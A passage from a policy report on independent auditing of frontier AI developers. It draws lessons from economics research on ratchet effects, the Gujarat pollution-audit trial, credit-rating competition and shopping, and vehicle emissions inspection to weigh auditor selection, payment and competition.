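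Complex incentives could make developers slower to learn to withhold unfavourable results. In field and laboratory experiments, Huffman and colleagues found that complicated incentive schemes led workers to put in more effort than a fully rational worker would, because they overlooked some of the incentives. A developer may likewise be frank in its early audits because it does not yet know how auditors will use what they learn. If so, early candour would be weak evidence of how the developer will behave once it has seen the consequences.

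Cardella and Depew removed most of this uncertainty. They paid people at Texas Tech University to assemble fundraising letters for the university's alumni association in two ten-minute periods. In the baseline condition, participants earned 20 cents a letter throughout. In the individual condition, a participant who completed more than 29 letters in the first period earned 10 cents a letter in the second.

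In the individual condition, a participant who could complete 35 letters and then 45 would earn $11.50 by working at full speed. Stopping at 29 in the first period would raise this to $14.80, because holding back six letters would cost $1.20 immediately but save $4.50 later.

Many participants saw this. In the first period, participants completed an average of 34.6 letters in the baseline condition and 29.4 in the individual condition. In the individual condition, 71% completed 29 or fewer, compared with 24% in the baseline, and 36% completed exactly 28 or 29, compared with 2% in the baseline. The difference in averages is also statistically significant when each session counts as one observation (p = 0.004).

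Participants in Cardella and Depew's experiment did real work, and nobody told them how able they were. But the experimenters announced the threshold and the pay cut in advance and applied them automatically, so participants did not have to guess whether an employer would exploit what it learned. This is probably one reason they held back without the practice that participants in other experiments needed. The closest equivalent in AI is a rule that a specified test result triggers a costly safeguard. A developer can respond to such a rule from the first audit, but may need several audits to learn how an individual auditor reacts.

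Cardella and Depew also found that holding back reduced participants' later productivity, probably because they had less practice. AI developers could harm themselves in a similar way by concealing a weakness from an auditor, since they would lose the auditor's help in understanding it.

### Evidence from farms, schools and workplaces

Field evidence is harder to interpret, because researchers rarely know how much a person could have achieved without holding back. *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (2014) partly avoids this problem with an experiment by Bellemare and Shearer at a tree-planting firm. Workers could receive a higher piece rate later if they produced little enough in a trial period. According to Cardella and Depew, the workers produced less in that period than in a control period. They therefore held back in their normal job, but the experiment took place within one firm,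 so it does not show whether competition would have stopped them.

Allen and Lueck (1999) looked for the ratchet effect in farm tenancies, using data on whether farmers paid a cash rent or a share of the crop. A landowner who sees a good harvest might demand harder terms the next year, which would discourage the tenant from farming as well as possible. Allen and Lueck found limited evidence of the effect in crop-share contracts and concluded that it could not explain which kind of contract landowners and tenants chose.

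Tenants who can move to other land may have little to fear from a demanding landowner, so Allen and Lueck's result could fit the excess-firms condition. But they did not study competition, so their data cannot confirm this. Cardella and Depew offer other explanations. The ratchet effect may be unimportant in modern farming, or the analysis may have missed it by assuming that whether a landowner has a new or an existing tenant is unrelated to the other influences on the contract. That assumption would fail if, for instance, tenants left the landowners who raised their demands most.

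Competition between landowners should also do more to make tenants reveal their own skill, which they can take to another farm, than to make them reveal the quality of the land.

Macartney (2016) studied teachers who could earn bonuses if their students' performance exceeded a target. Student performance fell in ways that fit the ratchet effect, presumably because teachers expected good results to bring harder targets later. According to Cardella and Depew, Macartney inferred from student performance that teachers made less effort. The setting is closer to a regulator than to a market of employers, because teachers cannot keep the same job and choose someone more generous to set their targets.

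Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, use a theoretical model to show that tests in earlier research can find a ratchet effect where none exists. They propose measuring how past performance changes the perceived difficulty of later targets, and do this using nine annual surveys of managers and executives from 2011 to 2019. Their criticism may not apply to Macartney's method, but it is a reason not to treat every link between past results and later effort as evidence of deliberate restraint.

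Pollution regulation may be the closest parallel to AI safety. A firm that develops a cleaner technology shows the regulator that a stricter standard is possible, so it may decide not to develop the technology. Puller (2006) analysed theoretically how firms can use innovation to influence standards in this way, but did not estimate how much innovation they hold back.

Competition among the regulated firms could encourage them to reveal a new technology even though they all answer to the same regulator. A firm may gain from a stricter standard if it can meet it cheaply and its rivals cannot. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards might similarly show them to a regulator in the hope that its competitors would have to match them, but it would have no similar reason to reveal a weakness.

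### Where an auditor differs from an employer

None of these studies has the agent pay the principal to judge it on behalf of others. In the food stand experiment, workers paid firms only for the use of a stand, and the firms wrote no reports that they could soften to keep workers as customers. An auditor that competes for clients can lower its demands, as the firms did, but it can also mislead outsiders about what it found, which the experiment does not test.

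The food stand experiment also includes no one outside the contract who suffers when a principal fails to act. When firms outnumbered workers, 70% of firms that had seen high output still charged the low rent. Workers were candid because firms mostly refrained from using what they learned. In a safety audit, the same restraint could leave the public exposed to a weakness that the auditor knew about.

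Researchers could test this by adding a third participant who loses money whenever an able worker pays the low rent. They could measure whether firms charged the high rent more often to protect that person, and whether able workers hid their ability more often in response. They could also let firms send the third participant a report, to see whether competition made the reports less accurate.

The experiments also don't cover the case where one body sets the standard for all the competing auditors. If a single authority saw every worker's output and set the rent for both food stands, revealing would again bring 69 and hiding 92.5, even with a second firm.

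Cardella and Depew's group conditions offer some evidence on how people respond to a common standard. The researchers put participants in groups of seven and cut everyone's pay in the second period if four or more completed over 29 letters in the first. Each person could work at full speed and hope that others would hold back. Participants averaged 33.5 letters, close to the baseline of 34.6, and only 29% completed 29 or fewer. Making the penalty collective removed most of the incentive to hold back.

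The ratchet effect returned when Cardella and Depew let other groups talk privately for three minutes before work began. Their agreements were not binding, and nobody could see how many letters the others completed. Even so, the average fell to 31.7 and the share who completed 29 or fewer rose to 53%. The fall in the average is less certain than in the individual condition (p = 0.109 when each session counts as one observation), but the median fell more clearly, from 34 to 29.

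A regulator that tightened its rules only after most developers had revealed a certain weakness might therefore get more candour than one that responded to each developer separately. But there are only a few frontier developers, so each would know that its own disclosure could trigger the tighter rules. They can also talk regularly, including through the Frontier Model Forum, which makes it easier for them to agree on what to tell auditors than it was for seven strangers with three minutes to plan.

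## A randomised trial of who chooses and pays the auditor

Unlike the food stand experiment, a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat could test whether auditors soften their findings to please a client, because a second person can measure a factory's pollution and compare the result with the auditor's. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the trial, which compared plants that chose and paid their auditors with plants that did neither.

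### How plants bought clean reports

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke. As safeguards, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

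Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Textile plants were by far the most common kind in the trial, and a proper audit of one cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and reports could be bought for as little as 10,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) add in an earlier draft that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting.

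The audit readings also clustered suspiciously just under the legal limit, which for particulates in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that chose their own auditor, 73% of audit readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% exceeded it. When independent engineers measured the smoke again, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit. If plants had been saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had, so auditors seem to have written down a figure just under the limit by default, even for some clean plants.

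### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them stayed under the old system. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
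- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Reports became much more accurate, though not perfect.

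| Measure | Plant chose and paid | Random draw and central pool |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Firms could work under both systems at once, and in 2010, 15 of the 34 active firms did. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at a plant in the new scheme than at one outside it. The change therefore did not come from honest firms joining the new scheme while dishonest ones stayed out.

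Plants in the new scheme also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports this as a 28% fall. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

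Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This matches the regulator's record, since it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report changed a plant's behaviour only when the plant expected the regulator to act on it. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to the charity that funded the work, describes a parallel trial that doubled government inspections from two to four a year. In preliminary results, inspectors cited more violations but pollution did not fall significantly, perhaps because there were still several steps between a citation and a penalty.

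### Which change mattered

With only 473 plants, Duflo and colleagues could not test each change separately, so the trial does not show what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. They expect the changes to depend on one another. An auditor could keep the fixed fee and also take a bribe if no one re-measured, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients without random assignment. If auditors had been randomly assigned at the old price, the fee would not have covered the measurements.

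The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Pollution reported under the new scheme had been falling during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began at the start of 2010. Reports under the old system showed no such jump. The bonus is the most likely explanation, although something else could have changed at the same time.

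The higher fee probably mattered less. An auditor who started taking real samples spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit and received 21,000 rupees more than the usual price, so on average taking real samples was no more profitable than inventing readings had been.

### Client choice and the number of auditors

Both groups of plants used the same pool of certified firms, 42 in the first year and 34 in the second, so the number of auditors cannot explain why one group's reports were more accurate. Under the old system, a pleased client might hire the auditor again, whereas under the new one the client's opinion did not affect the auditor's income. A market with dozens of auditors can therefore produce fairly honest reports if clients do not choose among them and someone checks the work.

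The trial does not show whether fewer auditors would have been more honest if plants had still chosen them. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that American experience suggests concern for reputation is not enough without oversight. Credit ratings and vehicle inspection, which later sections cover, offer better evidence on the effect of more competitors.

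Under the old system, plants could not keep the same auditor for more than three years, but false reports were still common because each plant could choose a lenient successor. Mandatory rotation would do little to prevent audit shopping in AI if developers also chose each new auditor.

### When nobody can repeat the measurement

A second auditor could check some AI tests in the same way as a pollution reading, by repeating them. For example, the auditor could run the same hacking problems on a stored copy of a model and compare scores, provided the developer kept that exact version. But if two auditors disagree about whether a model would work against its developer, a third may be unable to tell who is right. A bonus for agreement would then encourage auditors to give the answer they expect from the others, and would reward auditors who share a flawed method.

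Bunching would also be hard to detect in AI audits because developers mostly write their own thresholds and frontier models undergo only a few audits a year. Duflo and colleagues, by contrast, had a fixed legal limit and 566 pairs of readings from the old system alone.

Instead of re-measuring, one can test an auditor on a case with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) that whoever hires a monitor secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. The suggestion on LessWrong to send auditors models with planted faults is essentially the same idea. Such a test would catch an auditor that overlooked or hid the planted fault, but an auditor could pass and still miss faults of a kind that nobody knows how to plant.

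Evidence from Italy suggests that random assignment can help even without systematic re-measurement. Italian mayors used to choose the auditors who oversaw their budgets. In 2011 the national government replaced this choice with a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared municipalities that had already switched with those that had not yet done so. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, because municipalities collected more property tax. The effect was larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment.

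These auditors advised municipalities throughout a three-year term, so their work was more like an embedded evaluator's than a pollution tester's. But Vannutelli measured budgets, not the accuracy of audit reports. The reform also changed who the auditors were, since almost 14,000 people joined the list and made up about 60% of it. In the abstract of a later version, Vannutelli reports that the effects also increased with auditors' expertise, which may indicate a trade-off between bias and information. A random draw can replace a friendly auditor who knows the client well with an independent one who understands less.

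### A common fund for AI audits

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would both choose and pay auditors. Each leading developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set entry requirements for auditors and rotate them. Auditors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

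Even $10 million in contributions would buy at least 16 of the simplest full audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. But $50 million is only a quarter of what Anthropic expects to spend on its partnership with Accenture in an average year, so the fund might not cover continuous access at every large developer.

Pooling would make an auditor's income depend less on whether any one developer is satisfied. If five developers contributed equally and one withdrew after a harsh report, the fund would lose 20% of its income, and the auditor responsible would bear only part of that loss. But the fund's managers would still have a reason to keep contributors happy, and could do so by choosing lenient auditors. This risk is more serious because Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money. Making contributions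 mandatory and choosing auditors at random would reduce the risk.

Gujarat adopted both in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants across the state now pay a fixed cost for their audits, and software assigns the auditors, which leaves plants and the regulator no discretion. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India followed in August 2025 with national rules that include random selection and bar auditors from projects where they have previously consulted. Clients may still try to regain their choice, as large Italian municipalities did in 2019 when they negotiated the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees again.

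Auditors would still depend on developers for access even if someone else paid them. Plants in Gujarat had to admit the auditor randomly assigned to them, and the regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit. About 30% of plants still submitted none, mostly by claiming that the rule did not apply to them, and the new scheme did not significantly change that share. An AI developer with no legal duty to be audited could refuse an auditor it feared.

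### Drawing from a short list

Random assignment requires several eligible auditors, and many AI audits would have few. Suppose five auditors can test frontier models but only two can test biological risks. If one of those two has a conflict of interest, only the other can be chosen. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts hold equity in developers, so such conflicts are common. They suggest that where a long waiting period after leaving a developer would exclude too many people, recent employees could work on narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. This would keep their expertise available but would not increase the number of lead auditors eligible for selection.

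When the list of auditors is short, the rules for joining it matter almost as much as the draw. A developer that persuaded the organisers to exclude its strictest auditor from a list of four would remove one of the draw's four possible outcomes. It could also exclude that auditor through security vetting like OpenAI's. An independent body would therefore have to approve auditors before the draw and require reasons for any later objection.

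Re-measurement also requires extra auditors. The engineers in Gujarat came from colleges that never audited these plants themselves, so they had no audit business to lose. If the list had only two AI auditors, each could be checked only by the other, and both could gain by being lenient. The British and American government institutes could do the checking instead, if developers had to give them access.

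Frequent draws mean more time spent on set-up. Assume that each new auditor needs nine weeks to get started, about as long as OpenAI took to reach its November agreements, and that each draw is among four auditors. A yearly draw then changes the auditor three times out of four, so set-up takes nearly seven weeks a year on average. A draw every three years cuts this to just over two weeks a year.

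Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where a new auditing relationship is costly to set up. Longer terms need not make auditors lenient, since Italian budgets improved as soon as the new auditor arrived and stayed better for the whole three-year term. However, personal ties may be harder to avoid in AI. Vannutelli found that the Italian gains came mainly from places whose new auditor lived at least an hour away, and few AI auditors have that much social distance from developers.

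Random assignment could also make developers less candid. A developer that cannot leave a demanding auditor loses the protection that made able workers in the food stand experiment willing to reveal their ability. The fixed fee prevents an auditor from charging more after learning of a weakness, but the auditor can still demand further tests and safeguards. Candour mattered less in Gujarat because auditors could sample a plant's smoke and waste water themselves. Even there, plants knew when auditors would visit and could run their filters harder on those days, and an AI developer has many more ways to choose what its auditor sees.

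## Credit ratings: what happened when a third agency entered

The Gujarat trial changed who chose the auditor but not the number of auditors. Credit ratings offer evidence on the effect of adding a competitor, because in the American corporate bond market a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival to Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's while borrowers still paid for their own ratings.

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade, and lower ones as speculative grade. The agency is paid by the issuer, the company or bank that sells the debt, and investors can read the rating for free. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that in 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500, so rating a $500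 million bond could cost about $212,500. An issuer that dislikes a rating can sometimes decline to publish it and go to another agency.

Charging issuers seems to have raised ratings before any new agency appeared. Moody's was already charging issuers when S&P began to in 1974. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, a research review by Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017), describes a study of the switch by Jiang et al. (2012). S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's, but rose to about the same level after S&P started charging issuers. They rose more for riskier bonds and for bonds from large, frequent issuers.

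### Fitch's growth and its rivals' ratings

In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. Its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's share to measure competition and tested whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more in industries where Fitch gained more business, controlling for anything that affected all industries in the same year.

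Fitch's market share measures the strength of the third agency more than the number of agencies. Fitch bought two smaller rivals in 2000, and its share rose especially fast that year, so part of the measured increase in competition came from mergers that reduced the number of agencies. Becker and Milbourn found similar effects on rating levels when they excluded 2000.

A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) went with an average increase of 0.19 of a step in companies' ratings, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and controlled for their accounts, the effect shrank to one company in nine, with weaker statistical support. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17. The increase was larger for heavily indebted companies, which have more to gain from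 a good rating.

Ratings also became less informative. Investors demand a higher yield on riskier debt, so an accurate rating should be closely related to a bond's yield. In about 110,000 trades by insurance companies, this relationship was about a third weaker when Fitch had 31% of an industry's ratings than when it had 13%.

The most direct test is whether ratings predicted default three years later. The ratios in the table come from Becker and Milbourn, and the default rates are approximations derived from their published coefficients.

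| Fitch's share | Default rate, investment grade | Default rate, speculative grade | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 7.7 |
| 31% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.2 |

The default rate among speculative-grade companies fell by more than half, which simple leniency would not produce. If S&P had merely promoted its safest speculative-grade companies to investment grade, the default rate should have risen in both groups, because the companies left behind would be riskier on average. This comparison makes no allowance for the year, so economic changes that mainly helped weak companies could explain part of the fall.

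When Becker and Milbourn controlled for year, industry and company accounts, the link between ratings and default still weakened by almost two-thirds. When they allowed ratings to predict default better in some years and industries than in others, the estimated weakening roughly halved and became only weakly significant. Such a demanding test was bound to be imprecise because the data included fewer than 200 defaults.

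### Whether competition was the cause

Ratings shopping by issuers is unlikely to explain the higher ratings, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States. They can do this from published accounts, whether or not the issuer pays. Bonds with a Fitch rating also tended to have slightly lower ratings from S&P and Moody's, so issuers' choices about whether to use Fitch would have hidden some of the effect of competition. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely weakened the two agencies' incentive to protect their reputations, by reducing the future income a good reputation would bring.

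But Fitch did not enter industries at random, and if it grew fastest where companies were becoming safer, ratings would have risen there without any leniency. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and growth in an industry's debt or profits. Accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch's share was large as where it was small, so Fitch had apparently not sought out industries that were hard to judge.

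Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's growth in each industry from its 1995 share, since Fitch later grew fastest where it had started small. Estimates based on this predicted growth can't reflect Fitch's response to later events. They were larger than the original estimates, but they varied so much that Becker and Milbourn advise against relying on their size.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined Becker and Milbourn's result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved features of industries. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for lasting differences between industries, so the objection matters most where an industry changed during the period. For example, lenders might have become more willing to refinance builders during a housing boom, making builders safer in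 ways their accounts did not show. If Fitch expanded in construction at the same time, builders' ratings and Fitch's share would rise together even if no agency changed its standards.

That could explain higher ratings but not, by itself, why ratings became less informative. Safer companies deserve better ratings, and those ratings should still track yields and defaults. The evidence that Fitch's growth made ratings less accurate therefore seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that it made them more generous. Bae, Driss and Roberts still regard the effect of competition on corporate bond ratings as an open question. Even on Becker and Milbourn's main estimates, ratings rose by only a fraction of a step.

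### Entrants with stricter standards

When S&P began rating insurance companies, the result was the opposite. A.M. Best had previously been the only agency in that market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that S&P held insurers to a higher standard than A.M. Best did for a similar rating. Within each A.M. Best grade, the insurers that chose to get a second rating from S&P were better than average.

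An invented example shows why strictness can attract clients. Suppose A.M. Best gave an A to every insurer with a quality between 60 and 80, spread evenly, so customers valued an A-rated insurer at 70. If S&P gave its own A only to insurers above 70, customers would value insurers with both grades at 75. A lenient S&P would have had little to offer these insurers, because they already had an A. S&P therefore gained business by helping good insurers stand out from mediocre ones.

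A new AI auditor could do the same by offering a harder test to developers with strong safeguards, provided customers could distinguish it from existing auditors' tests.

Who pays the new agency may also matter. Egan-Jones, a small American agency, earns its fees from investors instead of issuers. According to Bae, Driss and Roberts, Xia (2014) found that after Egan-Jones began rating a company, S&P's ratings of that company fell and responded more to market measures of risk. The prices of the company's securities also reacted more strongly when S&P changed its rating. Because issuers did not pay Egan-Jones, it could expose S&P's leniency without competing to offer them favourable ratings.

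Rating agencies that lose business tend to become more generous. A study of companies in many countries by Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues found that global agencies inflated their ratings more after their market power declined (summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST, 2023). Baghai and Becker (2020) studied S&P, which lost much of its business in rating securities backed by commercial mortgages after its reputation in that market was damaged. Its ratings then became more generous than its competitors'. Issuers chose the agencies, so S&P had a reason to be generous even though stricter ratings might have won back investors' trust.

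A small agency may face this pressure most of the time. Bae, Driss and Roberts also describe a study by Bae et al. (2016), which found that DBRS, a Canadian agency, gave Canadian bonds favourable ratings when it faced strong competition from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, especially if the issuer relied heavily on debt. Investors gave DBRS's ratings less weight than those of the three larger agencies. A new AI auditor with one or two clients may be in a similar position.

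### Shopping and leniency in complex products

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). They divided each CDO into slices. The safest slice was paid first and usually had an AAA rating. Agencies could not rate these products from public accounts, so the underwriter, the bank that arranged the sale, could block an agency it did not want by withholding information. It could also pay a small fee to break an agency's contract and hide its rating.

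*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tried to separate shopping from leniency, which it calls catering. If agencies were honest and issuers shopped, a CDO with two AAA ratings should be safer than a CDO with only one, because the issuer with one rating may have hidden a worse one. Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since they accepted a slightly lower yield when both S&P and Moody's had rated a CDO. Griffin and colleagues estimate that the second rating added about $1.5 million to the price of an average deal, three times the typical fee.

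CDOs with both ratings defaulted more often than those with only one. Among 2,790 CDOs, the odds of a formal default event for single-rated deals were about 0.28 times the odds for dual-rated deals, or 0.37 times after adjusting for the yield at issue. Only about 11% of deals had a single rating, and they may have differed in ways the data do not capture, but ratings shopping alone does not easily explain the result.

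Griffin and colleagues also had each agency's assumptions for 716 CDOs. S&P and Moody's often disagreed about the risk of the underlying loans. On average, their assumptions implied AAA slices that differed in size by 10.5%, yet they usually gave an AAA rating to the same slice. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P typically approved one about 7% larger than its own model allowed. In the opposite case, Moody's exceeded its own model by about 3.5%.

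The agencies later downgraded CDOs with large adjustments more than other CDOs. Those CDOs should have held up well if the agencies had good reasons for the adjustments, such as information that their models left out. When S&P had originally judged the loans riskier than Moody's had, it also downgraded the CDO further than Moody's did. The agencies apparently knew about the risks and set them aside to win business.

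Shopping for ratings put pressure on agencies to be lenient, although that leniency explains the ratings better than shopping itself does. The underwriter could tell one agency what another was likely to conclude. Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

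Two AI auditors who agree may therefore provide less assurance than they seem to, particularly if the developer tells each what the other has found. Auditors could guard against this influence by recording their conclusions before they hear about a rival's. Readers would also need to know when an auditor departed from its usual method. Griffin and colleagues recommend that rating agencies publish their assumptions and any such adjustments.

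Corporate bond issuers can still choose which additional agency to pay, and Kronlund (2020) found signs that they shop for favourable ratings. They tended to pick agencies that had rated their existing bonds relatively generously. Earlier studies mostly found little shopping in this market. Bae, Driss and Roberts suspect this is partly because researchers cannot see ratings issuers requested and then dropped.

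### A rule that requires two ratings

Since 2013 the European Union has required issuers of complex products to obtain and disclose at least two ratings. Agencies must also submit their ratings to a public platform, unless investors paid for them. In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) compared European securities issued in 1998–2007 with those issued in 2014–2018, in a sample of 12,469. They inferred shopping and leniency from the extra yield investors demanded over a safe benchmark.

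Over the whole period, investors demanded about 14% less extra yield on securities with more than one rating than on those with a single rating, which is consistent with suspicion that issuers were hiding bad ratings. They demanded about 15% more when agencies agreed than when agencies disagreed, which Karimov and colleagues interpret as suspicion of leniency. After the reforms, investors no longer demanded more when agencies agreed, and agencies agreed about 75% of the time, down from about 85% during the boom. There were still signs of ratings shopping, however. The rule does not stop an issuer from obtaining three ratings and publishing only the best two.

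The crisis had also made investors and agencies more cautious, and Karimov and colleagues do not claim to separate its effect from that of the rules. Their method measures only what investors believed, and investors in the CDO market had wrongly believed that two ratings made a product safer. The European results are therefore better evidence that trust recovered than that ratings became more accurate.

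For AI, a rule requiring two published audits would have the same gap if developers could commission a third.

### When a rule gives a rating its value

Some investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers and banks must keep more capital against bonds with lower ratings. A rating can therefore save an issuer money even if nobody believes it. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) examined why companies paid for a rating from Fitch when they already had ratings from S&P and Moody's. According to Bae, Driss and Roberts, the paper found that Fitch's rating lowered a bond's yield only when S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether the bond was investment grade and Fitch rated it investment grade. In those cases, the yield fell by about 0.4 percentage points.

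Kisgen and Strahan (2010) found something similar when the American securities regulator recognised DBRS's ratings in 2003. Borrowing became cheaper for companies that DBRS had rated higher than S&P and Moody's had, but not for those it had rated the same or lower. If recognition had simply made DBRS more credible, its lower ratings should have affected borrowing costs too.

Chinese banks are a more extreme case. *How Do Regulations Affect Credit Rating?* reports 180 upgrades and two downgrades of these banks from 2015 to 2017, when agencies loosened their standards. The upgraded banks did not get the cheaper credit that a higher rating should bring, except for those that reached AAA or AA+, which brought large regulatory advantages. Markets also reacted worse when the upgrade came from an agency other than the bank's existing one. Investors presumably saw that the bank had changed agency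 and inferred that it had shopped for a better rating. Readers of an AI system card could make the same inference about a developer only if the card named the previous auditor.

These rules make it harder to blame competition alone for inflated ratings because, as Cole and Cooley argue, issuers may need an agency's grade whatever investors think of it. AI audits have had little legal value of this kind, though the White House accord may create something like it. A developer's own safety framework can have a similar effect when a model is near a threshold, because a slightly more lenient finding could let the developer avoid expensive safeguards.

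In other respects AI audits look more like CDO ratings than corporate bond ratings, because the auditor often needs the client's help and the clients are few and powerful. In a model by Frenkel (2015), an agency that deals repeatedly with a few issuers can gain from a private reputation for leniency among them, because investors know less about its habits than the issuers do.

AI auditors would be harder to study than credit rating agencies. Researchers can compare bond ratings with daily yields and with a large enough number of later defaults, but an AI model's price is almost no guide to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Fitch could also start rating companies in an industry without every company's consent, whereas an AI auditor gets deep access only if the developer invites it. If Anthropic's audit results improved after Accenture began auditing it, for example, the reason could be that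 the audits were more lenient, that Anthropic's safeguards were better, or that Anthropic invited Accenture when it expected to do well.

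## Vehicle inspection and company audits: changing inspector to get a pass

A bond issuer has only a few rating agencies to choose from, but a driver whose car fails an emissions test can often try another garage nearby. Most American states that require these tests license private garages to do them. Drivers want the certificate and care much less about its accuracy, because other people breathe most of the exhaust.

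### Why garages help cars pass

Garages in California helped cars pass emissions inspections, even though a garage that also does repairs could profit by failing clean cars. In *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, Hubbard (1998) found that drivers could generally give garages a reason to help them pass. State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen vehicles a year at the roadside, where the result had no consequences for the driver. According to Hubbard's follow-up, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2001), the actions of private inspectors cut the share of cars that failed from about 40% to about 20%, after adjusting for differences between the cars. An inspector could warm up the engine before measuring the exhaust, or check the emission controls leniently.

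The exception was nearly new cars inspected at dealerships, which were no less likely to fail there than in the state's own tests. Warranties covered their emission repairs, so the driver had less to lose from a failure. AI developers pay to fix the problems an audit finds, so they have more to lose, like drivers without a warranty.

Inspectors were also stricter at chain stores such as Sears and at garages with many inspectors, where Hubbard thinks each inspector had less to gain from pleasing a customer. A large AI auditing firm might reduce the same incentive by paying its staff salaries that do not depend on keeping a particular client.

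Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit. Hubbard's earlier working paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, estimates that an independent garage lost 5.6 inspections a month in this way. But over 90% of cars that failed were retested at the same garage, usually on the same day, so the garage lost business mainly when the next inspection fell due. An AI auditor may likewise find out that a harsh report has lost it business only when the developer plans its next release.

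Hubbard thinks these incentives are strong because drivers can easily switch garages and believe that garages differ greatly. He suggests that easier switching could improve other markets, such as health care, where customers are less sceptical and changing provider is harder. But patients, unlike drivers seeking a pass, usually want an accurate diagnosis. AI developers want both useful knowledge and a credential, so easier switching between auditors could get them better private advice but make public reports less reliable.

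### One more garage nearby

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of local competition directly, using 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. For each station, Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks.

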